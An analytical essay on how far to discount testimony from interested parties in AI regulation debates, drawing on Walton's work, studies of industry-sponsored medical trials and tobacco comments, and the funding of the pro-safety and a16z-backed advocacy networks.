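Anyone can check the reasons given in an argument. The argument succeeds if its premises are true and support its conclusion, whoever makes it. Someone giving testimony asks the listener to take their word for something, and a speaker with money at stake may be lying, misremembering or leaving things out.

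### When a speaker's interests matter

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about benzene, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Similarly, fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, even though a16z profits when legislators believe this.

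The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that pointing to someone's interests is sometimes legitimate. In one of his examples, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that fixing the problem would cost too much. Bob replies that she is the president of a coal company. Walton thought her position was a fair reason to examine her argument more critically, since she might have left out evidence for the other side. Bob's reply becomes a fallacy if he treats it as proof that she is wrong or uses it to avoid answering her argument.

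Walton also thought the setting mattered. In a negotiation, everyone expects each side to pursue its own interests, so pointing them out adds little. A hidden stake matters more in a discussion that is supposed to weigh the evidence fairly. Legislators know that a registered lobbyist is arguing for a client, but readers of Fei-Fei Li's article on SB 1047 were not warned about a16z's stake in her company.

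### One sentence, offered in two ways

Suppose an investor tells a committee that a bill would cost a 20-person startup a tenth of its $5 million annual budget. He says the bill requires an outside audit, which costs $300,000 a year, and a compliance officer, who costs $200,000. A committee member can look up whether the bill requires an audit, ask an auditor for a price and check whether the bill covers a company that small. If it doesn't, the argument fails, whether an investor or a charity makes it.

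The investor might instead give no figures and say he knows this from working with dozens of founders. He may be right, because investors see accounts that outsiders don't. But the committee can't tell which founders he has in mind, or whether he has forgotten the ones who complied at little expense, so his stake in the bill is a good reason to give his word less weight.

Many real claims combine parts that others can check with parts they must take on trust. If the $300,000 came from a private conversation with a portfolio company, the investor's stake is a reason to doubt that figure, but not his arithmetic or his reading of the bill. The committee could get its own quote. If an auditor offered to do the work for $60,000, the cost would fall to 5.2 per cent of the startup's budget.

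Money can also distort a debate in which every argument is sound, because the richer side can pay more people to look for good points. To correct for this, a legislator has to look for the arguments that nobody paid to bring her, since discounting the ones she hears won't supply them.

### How much funding shifts findings

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product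 worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments at random just as well, and more reliably kept people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor. Some of the difference may not be bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

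The pattern also appears in the most cited clinical trials of 2019 to 2022. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

An example with invented figures shows how much to discount a sponsored result. Suppose half of all drugs work. Independent trials give favourable results for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 20 per cent of those that don't, while sponsored trials do so for 90 and 40 per cent. Sponsored trials are then 1.3 times as likely as independent ones to be favourable, close to the ratio in the review. A favourable independent trial raises the chance that a drug works from 50 to 80 per cent, and a favourable sponsored one raises it to 69 per cent. A doctor should therefore give the sponsored trial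 less weight, but not ignore it.

In AI policy, this finding applies best to measurements, such as an investor's estimate of compliance costs or a developer's tests of its own model. It also applies to the research on AI's economic effects for which Anthropic has promised $200 million (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). Readers of that research should ask who chose the questions and whether the researchers could publish without the company's approval.

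The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI policy research. Researchers could measure it because most trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to compare. Nobody has a similar set of AI policy studies. The finding also matters little in disputes over what a clause in a bill means, because readers can check the clause themselves.

### What the tobacco studies add

Other studies look at which sources people cite when they try to influence a rule. In *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) examined comments on a 2014 US proposal to regulate e-cigarettes, focusing on flavours. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that were not peer-reviewed and whose authors had conflicts of interest.

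*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) measures a similar pattern in the New Zealand parliament's 2020 consultation on e-cigarettes.

| | Tobacco and e-cigarette industry | Health organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 21 | 36 |
| Share of cited sources that were peer reviewed | 37% | 64% |
| Share connected to the tobacco industry | 15.5% | 4.3% |

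Peer review did not screen out the industry's influence, since 11 of the 18 tobacco-connected sources that the industry cited were peer-reviewed. The two sides also used some of the same evidence to support opposite policies. Industry groups cited research on teenage vaping to argue that e-cigarettes were replacing smoking, while most health organisations cited it to show that too many teenagers had started to vape. Knowing who funded the research would not have settled that disagreement, which was partly about whether to put smokers or teenagers first.

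The tobacco pattern only partly holds for AI. Tran and colleagues expected businesses commenting on federal AI proposals to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study. They found instead that 38 of the 779 organisations and individuals they examined accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities.

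One difference does resemble the tobacco findings. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. But AI researchers of all kinds routinely circulate papers before review, so a lack of review is a weaker sign of poor quality than it would be in medicine.

### Who pays for the case for regulation

The same standard applies to supporters of AI safety laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026). With the first gift, the company complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups, as Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports.

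Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action can't use either gift to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because money given for one purpose frees up money for another. Suppose the group had $60 million from other donors and planned to spend $20 million of it on public education. A $40 million gift for education would let it move that $20 million into campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

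Philanthropists have paid for much of the wider movement. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has given several hundred million dollars to work on AI safety over about a decade. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies.

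Horizon says it has no policy agenda, and Congress is short of staff who understand AI. But a legislator is likely to treat a fellow's advice as neutral staff work. By Walton's reasoning, that makes it more important for her to know who funds the fellow. Horizon's support from Open Philanthropy was public, but a legislator may not have looked it up.

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds many safety groups, were also among Anthropic's first investors. Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so he would no longer gain personally if its value rose. People who work for safety groups have a smaller financial interest, because a group that concluded AI was safe would have trouble raising money, much as a16z would struggle to raise a fund if it concluded that AI startups were a bad investment.

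The most direct conflict of interest during the SB 1047 campaign involved Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, and the bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, he said he would give up his shares and challenged the investors opposing the bill to do the same. The criticism was fair, but it didn't show whether audits would prevent accidents.

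Anthropic also asks lawmakers to take its word about facts. Representative Trahan decided to work on a federal bill after the company announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. Only selected organisations could use the model at the time, so most of Congress had to rely on Anthropic's account. The company benefits from a reputation for powerful models, so its account deserved the same caution as an investor's account of his founders' troubles.

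### The charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted small developers from its main duties. Sacks's work as a venture capitalist and Anthropic's revenue don't show that either man is wrong.

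The charge is plausible in one respect. Anthropic first published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one would demand little change from it and might demand more from a less careful rival. But its largest rivals had published similar policies, and the law placed few requirements on smaller ones. Anthropic had also asked for a weaker SB 1047, which would be odd for a company trying to burden its competitors with regulation. And it can't have been responsible for most of the more than 1,000 AI bills that states considered in 2025, since few of them concerned frontier safety.

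Anthropic's interests are clearer on exports. It has supported limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back the Chinese developers that compete with it. Readers therefore have reason to check its claims about China carefully, as they do with a16z's.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies use safety work to weaken regulation. Their main example is evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. Companies present these tests in their voluntary safety policies as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say the science is too young. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

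Both statements can be true, because a test may be good enough to warn a company of danger but too unreliable for a court to accept a pass as proof of safety. That supports flexible rules rather than none. Yew and Judge's evidence is more about how companies use safety claims than about what the companies privately intend, and they don't claim that the safety methods fail. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly notes that the government let industry expertise lead its work on AI testing, yet much of the industry fought even the narrow duties in SB 1047.

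Yew and Judge give other examples from a16z's side of the debate. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, and Google sought one in the EU's AI Act. Yew and Judge both have posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Their paper is modest evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't control what researchers publish at the places it supports.

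According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers made a third accusation when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

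The companies could have a financial motive, because each spends billions of dollars to keep up with the others, and a joint slowdown would save money. But executives can say similar things in public without agreeing to anything, and antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even a self-serving one. So the subscribers will probably need evidence of a private understanding. Such evidence would show that the companies broke the law, but not that AI development is going at a safe speed.

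### How the two sides compare

The two sides are easiest to compare by their election networks. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second gift would have brought the total to more than $100 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
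|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $140 million announced, about $76 million in filings | More than $100 million, by its own figures and Anthropic's |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, about $50 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Must it name its donors? | Yes, except those of its nonprofit | No, but its super PACs must name theirs |
| Would its main donors gain financially? | Probably | Unclear |

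Both networks are well funded. Outside elections, large technology companies spend far more on lobbying than safety groups do, although those companies don't always agree with a16z.

Supporters of regulation disclose less about their funding than their rhetoric about transparency might suggest. The public can identify the donors behind roughly half of what Leading the Future announced. Anthropic accounts for at most 40 per cent of Public First Action's money, and the nonprofit doesn't have to say who gave the rest. When it passes money to one of its super PACs, the filing may list only Public First Action as the donor. But Leading the Future has been less open about whom it pays, because it has made payments through Delaware companies.

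A donation on either side can easily pay for itself. If a16z keeps a fifth of its funds' profits, a rise of about 0.3 per cent in the $90 billion it manages would earn the firm $50 million. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it made its first gift, so a rise of about 0.01 per cent in its value would cover $40 million. It has since prepared for a record stock market listing and pledged at least 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*).

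The financial incentive is clearer for a16z than for Anthropic, because lighter rules would save a16z's portfolio companies money. Stricter rules would cost Anthropic money too, and the government's halt in June showed how badly a safety intervention can hurt it. But stricter rules might also help Anthropic by making customers trust AI more or by restricting open-weight competitors. Financial interest is therefore a somewhat stronger reason to discount a16z's testimony, though Anthropic's stake is large enough to justify checking what it says.

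### Disclosure and other remedies

The simplest remedy is for witnesses and authors to state their interests at the start. An investor could say that his firm owns shares in three companies the bill would cover, and a researcher could say that half her budget comes from a donor who supports it. House rules already require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants, payments from foreign governments and some positions in organisations with an interest in the hearing's subject, but not their investments or their employer's private donors. A newspaper could easily disclose an author's interests in one sentence of the biography.

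Voluntary disclosure is less reliable. At public hearings of the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco advisory committee, officials encourage speakers to disclose financial conflicts but let them speak if they don't, according to *Characteristics of Open Public Hearing Speakers* (2018). Of 108 speakers at 20 meetings, 48 reported a conflict, but it is not known how many of the others had one and didn't report it.

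Written disclosures also help readers trace the money behind a cited source. *Funding of evidence included within public comments* describes how researchers used disclosures in medical articles to find out whether device manufacturers had paid the people who wrote the evidence sent to Medicare. Congressional staff could do the same with studies of AI regulation if journals and think tanks consistently published disclosures.

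But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. A legislator who hears an investor declare his stake may also discount his argument too little.

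Forcing nonprofits to name their donors also raises a legal problem. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, because it could deter people from supporting unpopular causes. Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules for election spending, so Congress has a better chance of making nonprofits name the donors behind their contributions to super PACs than of making policy groups name every donor.

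Some people can give up their stake, as Hendrycks promised to do, but a venture capitalist would have to leave the profession to do so. Investors and developers can instead make their claims easier to check, so that legislators rely less on their word. a16z could publish anonymised compliance costs from its portfolio companies and explain how it chose which companies to include. Anthropic could let outside researchers repeat the tests behind its warnings.
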